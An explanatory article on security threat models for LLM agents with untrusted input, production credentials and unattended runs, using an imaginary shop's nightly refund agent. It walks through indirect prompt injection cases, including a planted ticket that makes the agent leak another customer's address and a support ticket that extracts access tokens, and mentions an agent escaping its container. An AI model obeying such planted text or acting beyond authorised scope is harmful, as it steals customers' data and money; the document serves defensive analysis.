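# Security threat models for LLM agents that combine untrusted input, production credentials and unattended execution

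## What kind of agent is this, and what does a threat model of it contain?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a model running in a loop with ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as a database query, a shell command, an email or a payment. Companies use agents to sort bug reports, review code, check deployments and answer customers. Some of these agents combine three properties. They read untrusted input, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. They hold production credentials, which are the keys and accounts that give access to live systems and real data. They also run unattended, so no person reviews an action before it takes effect.

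An imaginary but fairly ordinary online shop runs an agent at two o'clock every night. The agent reads the previous day's support tickets, looks up the customers in the shop's live database, and issues refunds where the shop's policy allows them. Anyone with a web browser can file a ticket. The agent holds a read-write database credential and a key to the shop's account with a payments company. Staff may or may not check the results in the morning.

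### The agent loop

The software around the model does more of the work than people tend to expect. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would run through the same one:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the night's task.
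2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here it requests all tickets opened since yesterday.
3. The software executes that call and appends the output, the full text of forty tickets, to the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and writes another call, a lookup of the first customer. The software runs the lookup with the database credential and appends the customer's record.
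5. The model writes a refund call with a payment number and an amount. The software sends it to the payments company with the key attached, appends the confirmation, and the cycle goes on until the model writes a closing message instead of a call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the shop, the software holds the keys, and they need never appear in the prompt. This helps protect the keys from theft, but an attacker who wants a refund doesn't need to steal them. The attacker only needs the model to request a refund with the right arguments, because the software will attach the key.

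The prompt also grows during a run. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, which lets OpenAI reuse earlier computation. The text of ticket seven is therefore still in the prompt when the model decides about ticket eight, which belongs to somebody else. When a run gets very long, Codex replaces the history with a compressed version.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

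Each item in the prompt carries a label. In Codex the labels are roles, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output has its own marking. Labeling the operator's text as instruction and the tickets as data doesn't fully separate the two, because the labels are also tokens (the units that make up a model's text) in the same sequence.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the code and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the engine can never interpret the text as code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against thinking of LLMs in the same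 way. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, but an LLM predicts the next token from all the text so far, and developers have no separate channel for data. The shop should still parameterise its customer lookup to protect the database from SQL in a customer's name, but that doesn't protect the earlier step, where the model processes a ticket and produces the lookup request.

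Developers can train the model to rank instructions by source. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking as a training objective and an expectation about behaviour, which the architecture does not guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

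There is some direct evidence on what the labels do inside a model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped the same passages in each of five role labels, and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening:

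- With the correct labels in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning.
- With all labels stripped out, the figure was 83%.
- With the whole conversation relabelled as user text, it was 85% again, and the label that the passages now really bore got 2%.

The text's style had outweighed its label. The same happened in the case that matters for the shop, where text phrased like a user's request arrives under a tool-output label. In three of the models the researchers tested, the classifier still gave a 79 to 88% probability that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

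Labels still have some value. In one of the same paper's experiments, a plain planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. "No reliable boundary" is therefore more accurate than "no boundary". Labels and training make a planted command less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. An attacker who can file any number of tickets can tolerate a low success rate.

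### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat text from someone without authority over the system as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks it first among risks to LLM applications. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction into the ordinary interface, for example to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that the agent will process while working.

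Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a web page for a system to retrieve, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text in, by email for instance. A support ticket is active delivery through a channel the shop itself set up.

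Whether an attack is direct or indirect depends on whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. A customer who chats with a support bot gives it requests, so an attack there is direct. The nightly agent takes its task from the shop and works through the tickets as material, so an instruction planted in a ticket is an indirect attack, even though a customer filed it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) adds that the attacker need not interact with the agent while it runs. A ticket filed in the afternoon can take effect that night.

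### Credentials

A credential is data that gives its holder access to a system, such as a password, an API key or an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind much of the delegated access on the web, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the service her password, it could do anything she can for as long as the password lasted, and she could cut it off only by changing the password, which would also cut off everyone else using it. An access token instead has a scope (what it opens) and a lifetime (how long it works), and it is issued with the owner's approval.

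Any credential an agent holds is worth checking for scope, lifetime and owner. The shop's credentials are poor on all three counts. Its database credential can read and write every customer table and works until somebody changes it. Its payments key can refund any payment the shop has ever taken and has no expiry date. Both belong to the shop as a whole, so the database and the payments company will treat whatever the agent sends as the shop's own request. In Hardt's protocol, the server serves the request if the token is valid, without considering why the request was made.

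Narrower credentials are the obvious remedy, but they are harder to specify for an agent than for a conventional program. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes among its open questions how to establish least privilege (only the access the task requires) when nobody can fully predict what actions the agent will need.

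### How an agent comes to run unattended

Usually someone configures a trigger in advance and isn't present when the agent runs. Anthropic's documentation for routines, which are saved configurations of its coding agent Claude Code, describes three kinds of trigger: a schedule, a web request from another program (often called a webhook), and an event in a GitHub code repository, such as a new issue or comment. Routines run without approval prompts. The agent can run shell commands, use every outside service the owner has left connected, and read secrets from environment variables, and its actions appear under the owner's name. GitHub (2026) announced similar triggers for its Agentic Workflows, and its documentation lists sorting incoming issues as a typical job.

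The choice of trigger changes what an attacker can do. With a nightly schedule, the attacker has to wait for the next run. With an event trigger, the attacker's message can both start the run and supply its text, and strangers can usually open issues on a public repository. When a web request triggers an Anthropic routine, the calling program can attach text, such as an error alert or a failing log, and the service adds that text to the routine's prompt as a user turn. If the log quotes something a visitor typed into a web form, the agent receives the visitor's words labeled as a message from its own user.

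"Unattended" describes actions more than runs. An agent that works all night and leaves proposed code changes for a person to merge is attended, because the person can review the changes before they take effect. The shop's refunds and database writes all take effect immediately, so a person who reads the refund log the next morning is too late to prevent a bad refund.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls the resulting failure a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the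 company's billing records. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The shop's agent is in the same position because it holds the shop's credentials while handling a stranger's ticket. David C thinks the agent's position is worse because an LLM is "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair a classical confused deputy.

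### A threat model for the support-ticket agent

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, against whom, and under what assumptions. Without one, nobody can say whether an agent is secure, because a strong enough attacker can defeat any system. The shop's threat model might read as follows.

| Part | What it settles | The support-ticket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the shop could lose | Money in the payments account; customers' personal data; the accuracy of the records; the database itself, which a write credential can also wipe |
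| Adversary | Who attacks, and why | Anyone who can file a ticket and wants money, data or disruption; no inside help |
| Adversary's control | What the attacker can and cannot change | Can choose the wording, number and timing of tickets, and the name and address in a customer record. Cannot change the agent's instructions, the tools' code or the model, and does not have the keys |
| Trust boundaries | Where text or requests pass between parties with different authority | Where tickets and customer records enter the prompt; where the model's tool calls reach the software that executes them |
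| Out of scope | What the analysis sets aside | Tampered model weights, malicious plugins, a break-in at the shop or the payments company, dishonest staff |

The customer record is easy to miss as untrusted input because it comes from the shop's own database, but the customer filled in the name and address. The record can also be used to steal data. If the shop's website shows customers their own account details, an attacker can log in and read whatever the agent writes into his record, so the agent can leak data without an email tool. He can also see whether a refund arrived, adjust his wording and try again the next night.

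*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an open agent system, covers attackers who supply only content, attackers who distribute malicious plugins, and hostile users of a shared installation. The shop's threat model includes only the attacker who supplies content. This attacker is deliberately weak, because if he can empty the payments account, the stronger ones hardly need separate discussion.

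Published threat models differ on how far to trust the LLM. Deng and colleagues count the model's weights and the machinery that runs them among the trusted components. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, call the agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intend to harm its user but planted text can misdirect it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, puts the LLM outside the trust boundary and treats it as an untrusted parser of text that an attacker may have written. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the shop can assume that nobody tampered with its model and still distrust the model's output once the prompt contains forty strangers' tickets. Mellafe Zuvic's view is the useful one for this agent because it directs attention to the second boundary in the table, where a tool call becomes an action.

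There are often few checks at that boundary. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether anyone authorised the specific values in a call, such as the amount of a payment and the account receiving it. The shop's software likewise issues a refund whenever the call names a real tool and its arguments have the right format.

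## Where do the OWASP lists place such an agent?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes top-ten lists of security risks to help developers and security teams decide what to fix first. Two of the lists apply to the support-ticket agent, which falls under several of their entries. Neither list has an entry for an agent that reads untrusted input, holds production credentials and runs unattended. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, by contrast, is based on how many risky properties an agent has.

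### One list for the model, another for the agent

OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Most entries treat the model as an application component that can take in hostile text, leak data, be trained on poisoned data or run up a large bill. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, treats the model as an actor that plans and takes steps across a workflow.

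The two lists overlap, because the LLM list already had an entry, excessive agency, about models that act. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post for the agentic list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say they felt they had to go deeper than that entry did. It is still the best place to start with the ticket agent, because it covers what an agent can do once its model has gone wrong.

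### Excessive agency and its three root causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry as it stood in the previous edition, defines the risk as a vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The cause of the bad output doesn't matter. A model that misreads an honest ticket and a model that follows a planted instruction both count. OWASP names three root causes:

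- **Excessive functionality.** The agent's tools can do things its task does not require. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for example, and picks a plugin that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** The account behind a tool opens more than the task requires. A tool meant only to read a database might connect under an identity that can also insert, update and delete.
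- **Excessive autonomy.** High-impact actions go ahead with no independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user.

The shop has the second problem, because both of its keys grant far more access than one night's tickets require, and the third, because nobody confirms refunds. Whether it has the first depends on how the developers built the tools. It does if, for example, a tool can run any query the model writes rather than only look up one customer by number.

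OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. Its plugin can also send mail, and an attacker's message gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this, one for each root cause: using a plugin that can only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on every message. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

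Whether a power is "excessive" under this entry depends on the agent's task. The shop should remove the agent's power to wipe the database, because the agent has no use for it. But the agent needs the power to pay out refunds to do its job.

Some practitioners dislike the entry's emphasis on restricting agency. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told the security company ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He would rather invest in fast feedback than in more gates. Feedback might well stop the shop's agent from repeating a bad refund every night for a month, but it does less to prevent the first one.

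### The ticket agent's entries

Each of the agent's three properties corresponds to entries on both lists. The table uses the 2026 numbers for the LLM list, where excessive agency is LLM03. In the 2025 edition, excessive agency was LLM06 and LLM03 was supply-chain risk, so readers need to check which edition an article uses if it cites only a number.

| Property | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | In the shop |
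|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The model follows a request planted in a ticket |
| Production credentials | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM03 Excessive Agency (permissions) | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The shop's keys open every customer record and every past payment |
| Unattended execution | LLM03 Excessive Agency (autonomy) | ASI02; also ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution if the agent can run code | Refunds and database writes take effect with no review |

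*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the agentic list's leads, gives a mechanism and an example for each entry. ASI02 covers the misuse of legitimate tools. An attacker influences which tool the agent picks or what arguments it passes, and every step stays within the agent's permissions. This closely describes a fraudulent refund. ASI03 covers authority that an agent should not have had. In the slides' example, a powerful GitHub token leaks from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker uses the second agent as a confused deputy to make a private repository public. The shop's agent was deliberately given its keys, so its case resembles that example more in its result than in its mechanism.

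Whether ASI05 applies depends on the agent's tools. Sotiropoulos's example is Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent that visited an attacker's web page, ran the commands it found there and broke out of the container meant to confine it. A coding agent with a shell, such as a Claude Code routine, can do the same, but a ticket agent limited to lookups and refunds can't.

Of the remaining agentic entries, ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) matters most here. Sotiropoulos includes the short-term prompt as well as long-term storage, and the ticket agent is vulnerable through both. Ticket seven is still in the prompt during ticket eight, and text the agent writes into a customer record may come back into its prompt on another night. The other entries matter less. ASI07 (insecure communication between agents) and ASI08 (cascading failures) mostly concern systems of several agents. ASI04 (supply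 chain) and ASI10 (rogue agents) largely involve compromised components or an agent that departs from its purpose by itself, which the shop's threat model leaves aside. ASI09 covers people who trust an agent's confident explanation and approve something harmful, but an unattended agent has no approver to mislead.

A single theft can involve most of these entries. For example, an attacker with an account at the shop could file a refund ticket and add a paragraph telling the agent to copy another customer's address into the attacker's own record.

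1. The software adds the ticket to the prompt, and the model treats the added paragraph as an instruction. This is prompt injection (LLM01), and because the agent is now working toward the attacker's aim, it is also goal hijack (ASI01).
2. The model writes a lookup of the other customer, then an update to the attacker's record. Both are ordinary calls to tools the agent is supposed to have (ASI02).
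3. The database carries out both, because the credential covers all customers and allows writing (LLM03 and ASI03).
4. Nobody reviews the update before it takes effect (LLM03 again, this time for autonomy).
5. The attacker logs in the next morning and reads the address on his account page. The shop has disclosed personal data through an unauthorised channel (LLM02).

A company that assigns each entry to a different team could see this theft as five modest problems. The database team sees valid requests made with a valid credential, and the team responsible for the model sees one instruction that got through. The overlap between entries also makes incidents hard to count, because anyone who has to put the theft in a single category must choose between how the attacker got in, the missing limit and the harm.

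### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ranked its earlier LLM lists by expert judgement. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe how the list they lead came to use records of real incidents as well.

The expert half was a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. That is far fewer than the hundreds of experts OWASP (2026) credits in its September press release with contributing to the edition.

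For the incident half, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from three public databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) and from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models independently assigned each record to one of the 20 risks or marked it out of scope, and 6,639 records received a usable label. Of those, 2,394 were out of scope, such as reports of facial recognition systems misidentifying people. That leaves 4,245 of the 7,714 records as evidence about language models.

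The labels also vary in accuracy. According to human checks, 93% of the records labelled as prompt injection were labelled correctly, compared with 13% of those labelled as weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical representations that many systems use to search documents). A statistical model then adjusted each count for such errors and produced a range of plausible incident rates for each risk.

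OWASP combined the halves with fixed weights:

score = 0.75 × expert vote + 0.25 × incident rate

Both terms are first converted to a common scale, each risk's distance from the average, so that they can be added. Lambros and Wilson repeated the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values, which gives each risk a range of positions. The vote alone determines the positions of three risks whose incident data was too poor to use: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (an application that lets someone use up unlimited computing or money).

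Prompt injection's place in the list depends heavily on the weights given to expert rankings and incident data. Experts ranked it first, but it came twelfth of the 20 candidates in the incident data, which alone would have left it out of the top ten. A rough version of the blend that uses only rank order gives it 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where a lower score means a more serious risk. A risk ranked second on both measures would score 2 and finish ahead of it. Lambros and Wilson's own rank-only blend puts sensitive information disclosure first, while their fuller method puts prompt injection first. They report the two as joint leaders.

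The two halves agree only weakly. Lambros and Wilson measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Prompt injection's incident rank of twelfth is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th place.

### Does good defence explain the low count?

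OWASP prefers the more flattering of two explanations for the gap between first and twelfth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the new list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Lambros and Wilson likewise say that defences mostly hold and that the record contains only the attacks that got through.

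Alternatively, such attacks happen and the databases miss them, as Lambros himself argues in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but prompt injection often involves no faulty version and no patch, and frequently no vendor agrees that anything is broken.

Several facts favour under-recording over strong defences as the explanation. About 95% of the labelled records come from the vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so defensive work that finds an injection flaw in a product should, if anything, add an entry. The records also don't count blocked attacks, and that count would be needed to support the defence explanation. Two other risks show the same pattern. The experts ranked persistent memory poisoning 4th and exploitation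 of MCP tool interfaces (a common way of connecting agents to tools) 7th, but both come 16th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson attribute those two gaps to the threats being new and don't mention strong defences. Poor recording would account for both of them as well as the gap for injection.

This method would almost entirely miss the shop's agent. The shop built it for its own use, so there is no product for a CVE entry to describe, and even some publicly demonstrated attacks on widely used agents have no CVE. A theft through the ticket queue would probably enter the data only if a journalist wrote about it. Each record also gets only one category, so the theft of the address might well be classified as a disclosure.

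Defence still has some effect. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, plainly worded planted commands nearly always failed against most models, and failed attacks leave no incident to report. But Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that few incidents are recorded because defences work. Under-recording seems to explain more of the gap, though nobody has the data to measure how much each contributes. Either way, twelfth place is poor evidence that an agent like the shop's is safe from injection.

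### What moved between the editions

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | none |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
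| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose further in the new edition than excessive agency did, though much of the commentary has been about excessive agency, and the security company Invicti calls its rise the biggest on the list. The mistake may come from how Lambros and Wilson describe their results. They sort the ten risks into three tiers and call excessive agency the one clear mover, because it joined the middle tier while unbounded consumption stayed at the top of the lowest tier.

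Excessive agency's third place is also uncertain. Its plausible positions overlap with those of supply chain and of data and model poisoning, so the order of the three could easily have been different. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says the vote and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. In Lambros and Wilson's analysis, the vote and the record agree most clearly on sensitive information disclosure, which is near the top of both. Excessive agency is not among the five risks with the largest disagreements, but that is a weaker claim than Bargury's. Its rise in the list mostly shows that practitioners now worry more about what agents can do.

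### Adoption tiers and governance levels

Rankings of risks don't tell a company how closely to watch a particular agent. OWASP addresses that in a separate publication, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. One of its leads, Ariel Fogel, presented its framework in June 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reproduces the definitions. There are six adoption tiers:

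- **AT0, shadow AI:** staff use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval.
- **AT1, vendor embedded assistant:** the vendor controls it fully.
- **AT2, platform integrated:** an AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't execute arbitrary code.
- **AT3, citizen developer agent:** someone configures it on a low-code platform, and it acts on real data.
- **AT4, code executing agent:** it writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges.
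- **AT5, custom in-house agent:** the organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries.

A second scale has four levels of governance. At Level 0 the organisation does not recognise that agents carry distinct risks. At Level 1 it runs pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy. At Level 2 it has written policies, a named owner and a mandatory human in the loop for high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, graded autonomy, switches that pause an agent, and policies that software enforces. A company compares its agent's tier with its own governance level. If the governance falls short, the company either invests in controls designed for agents or cuts the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

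The ticket agent is AT5 if the shop's developers wrote it, and AT3 if an employee assembled it on a low-code platform. Its governance probably falls short of Level 2, because paying strangers from the company's account can fairly be called a high-impact decision and no human is in the loop. The framework is useful for noticing that mismatch, but less useful for noticing the combination of untrusted input, production credentials and unattended execution, because its tiers mainly sort agents by who controls them and what they can execute. Two AT5 agents can have identical tools even if one reads only the finance department's spreadsheets and the other reads tickets from the public.

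### In what sense is the combination the hardest case?

OWASP has not named a hardest kind of agent. Wilson comes closest to naming one in a column that Constantin (2026) summarises in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, an article for the news site The Next Web. Wilson argues that the hardest problems are now outside the model, and Constantin locates them in the tools, credentials and scopes an agent can reach. Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin advises reading the column with both roles in mind. Consistent with Wilson's argument, OWASP's general advice tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and to limit what can happen then. OWASP has since taken on an Agent Control Standard for enforcing such limits while an agent runs.

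Wilson recommends four limits: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity with narrow permissions, a policy check between the model and the systems it reaches, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. For the email assistant in OWASP's example, read-only access would stop the forwarding and still let the assistant do its job. The shop can't make its agent read-only, because the agent exists to pay refunds. The agent also has no logged-in user whose identity it could use, only a stranger's ticket. Human approval would work, but then the agent would no longer run unattended. That leaves the policy check, which would have to tell deserved refunds from undeserved ones partly from text the attacker wrote.

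The combination is hardest in the sense that several of OWASP's standard remedies would take away something the agent needs for its job, so the shop must rely heavily on the few that remain. This is an interpretation of the lists, and it compares only single agents facing an attacker who controls nothing but content. A group of agents that pass each other messages, or an agent with a malicious plugin, has risks the ticket agent doesn't. The shop can still defend the ticket agent by capping its refunds and limiting what its keys can access.

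## Why is the combination worse than its parts?

An agent with only one or two of the three properties can still cause trouble, but an attacker usually needs all three. Two rules of thumb from 2025 build on this idea, but they list slightly different properties from those of the shop's agent, so both need to be adapted somewhat.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned in June 2025 against giving one agent all of the following:

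- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data out

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can trick an agent into fetching private data and sending it out if the agent has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and an outward channel. The attacker needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, the private data to have something to steal, and the outward channel to receive it. Developers can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove, though there are many such channels. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address.

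A single tool can expose an agent to an attacker's instructions, give it access to secrets and let it send them out. Willison (2025) describes an attack of this kind that General Analysis devised against a connector for Supabase, a database service. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. The assistant can read the table because its database credential bypasses the rules that normally limit which rows a user can see. Setting the connector to read-only blocks this route because the assistant can no longer add the message.

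The trifecta covers only data theft. A fraudulent refund doesn't fit it, because the attacker needs no private information and takes only money from the shop. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's rule for filling it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) came out at the end of October that year. Its model, besides the trifecta, was a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Chromium's developers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

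- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a database row or a bank balance. A session ends when the agent restarts with a fresh prompt. Meta allows an exception for an agent that needs all three properties in one session, but that agent must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

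Meta's example is an email assistant much like OWASP's, and each property can be removed or restricted separately. Processing mail only from trusted senders would remove A. Running the assistant in a test environment with nothing sensitive would remove B. Letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, would restrict C.

The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. They still couldn't in June 2026, when OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

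The words "within a session" matter because text stays in the prompt after the agent has finished with its source. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system that grants agents temporary access and enforces Meta's rule. The system counts every property an agent has had during the session, including those it has lost. In the paper's example, an agent reads private code under the influence of a planted instruction, and the system later withdraws its access. The agent then asks to open a public pull request (a proposed code change that anyone can read). The system refuses because the private code may still be in the prompt.

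### A write credential counts twice

Meta's diagram of the rule places production settings and private user data under B, and write actions under C, so a key that can write to a live system usually provides both. With the shop's payments key, the agent can access a sensitive system and move money. With the shop's database credential, it can read private data and change records, and it can also communicate with customers, because they can see their own records. Either key, combined with a queue of public tickets, gives the agent all three of Meta's properties.

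Parkinson and colleagues give a similar example from software development. A developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older kind of access token that covers whole repositories. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. If that repository is public, strangers can write the issues, so the token completes the dangerous combination by granting write access that the task doesn't need.

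This leaves developers with less choice than "at most two of three" suggests. If the agent's job requires a write credential for a live system, the agent has both B and C, and the developer can only keep untrusted text away from it or supervise what it does. A read-only credential would separate B from C, but the agent couldn't pay refunds with it.

Unattended execution isn't one of Meta's three properties. It matters to the rule only because it removes the supervision that Meta requires for an agent with all three. An agent that reads strangers' text, holds a write credential and runs unattended breaks the rule and doesn't qualify for the exception, unless some software check is reliable enough to count as validation. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The shop's nightly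 refund run is one of these. Meta says it will continue researching supervision by other AI systems.

### The eight combinations

The shop could run its agent with any combination of the three properties. In the table below, an agent without untrusted input works from a list of payment numbers and amounts that staff typed. One without production credentials works on a test copy of the shop's systems, with fake customers and fake money. If the agent is attended, an employee approves every action before it takes effect.

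| Untrusted input | Production credentials | Unattended execution | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The agent makes an error with pretend money, and the employee loses some time |
| Yes | No | No | A planted instruction misleads the agent, and perhaps the employee who reads its output, but no real money can move |
| No | Yes | No | The agent proposes a wrong refund or a damaging database change, and the employee approves it by mistake |
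| No | No | Yes | The agent wrecks the test database overnight or runs up a large computing bill |
| Yes | Yes | No | An attacker gets a plausible fraudulent refund past the employee |
| Yes | No | Yes | An attacker steers the agent all night, wastes computing and, if the agent has internet access, uses it to send spam |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent misreads the list and pays wrong refunds all night, or wipes the live database |
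| Yes | Yes | Yes | An attacker pays himself refunds, copies customers' data or wipes the live database, and can come back every night until somebody notices |

When an agent has production credentials and runs unattended, its mistakes can be as destructive as an attack, because the same credentials set the upper limit on the damage in both cases. Meta's rule would still permit the agent that works unattended from the staff's list, because it has only B and C. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes production systems with few human interventions and reads only material from trusted authors. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes.

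An attack is worse than an accidental error because the attacker chooses what goes wrong. A mistaken refund usually goes to a real customer, whom the shop can ask to return it. An attacker picks the most profitable action the credentials allow, sends the money where the shop can't recover it, and files another ticket if the first one fails.

### A rough formula

A simple formula shows how the three properties multiply one another:

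expected loss = n × p × (1 − r) × L

- n is the number of hostile inputs the agent reads in some period, say a year.
- p is the chance that any one of them makes the agent attempt the harmful action.
- r is the share of those harmful actions that a review stops before they take effect.
- L is the loss the credential allows each time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers file 1,000 hostile tickets in a year and 0.5% of them succeed. Nobody reviews the refunds, and each success costs the shop $200,000. The shop can either hire a reviewer who stops 90% of bad actions or replace the key with one that limits each loss to $2,000.

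| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, broad key | 1,000 × 0.005 × 1 × $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reviewer, broad key | 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × $200,000 | $100,000 |
| No reviewer, narrow key | 1,000 × 0.005 × 1 × $2,000 | $10,000 |

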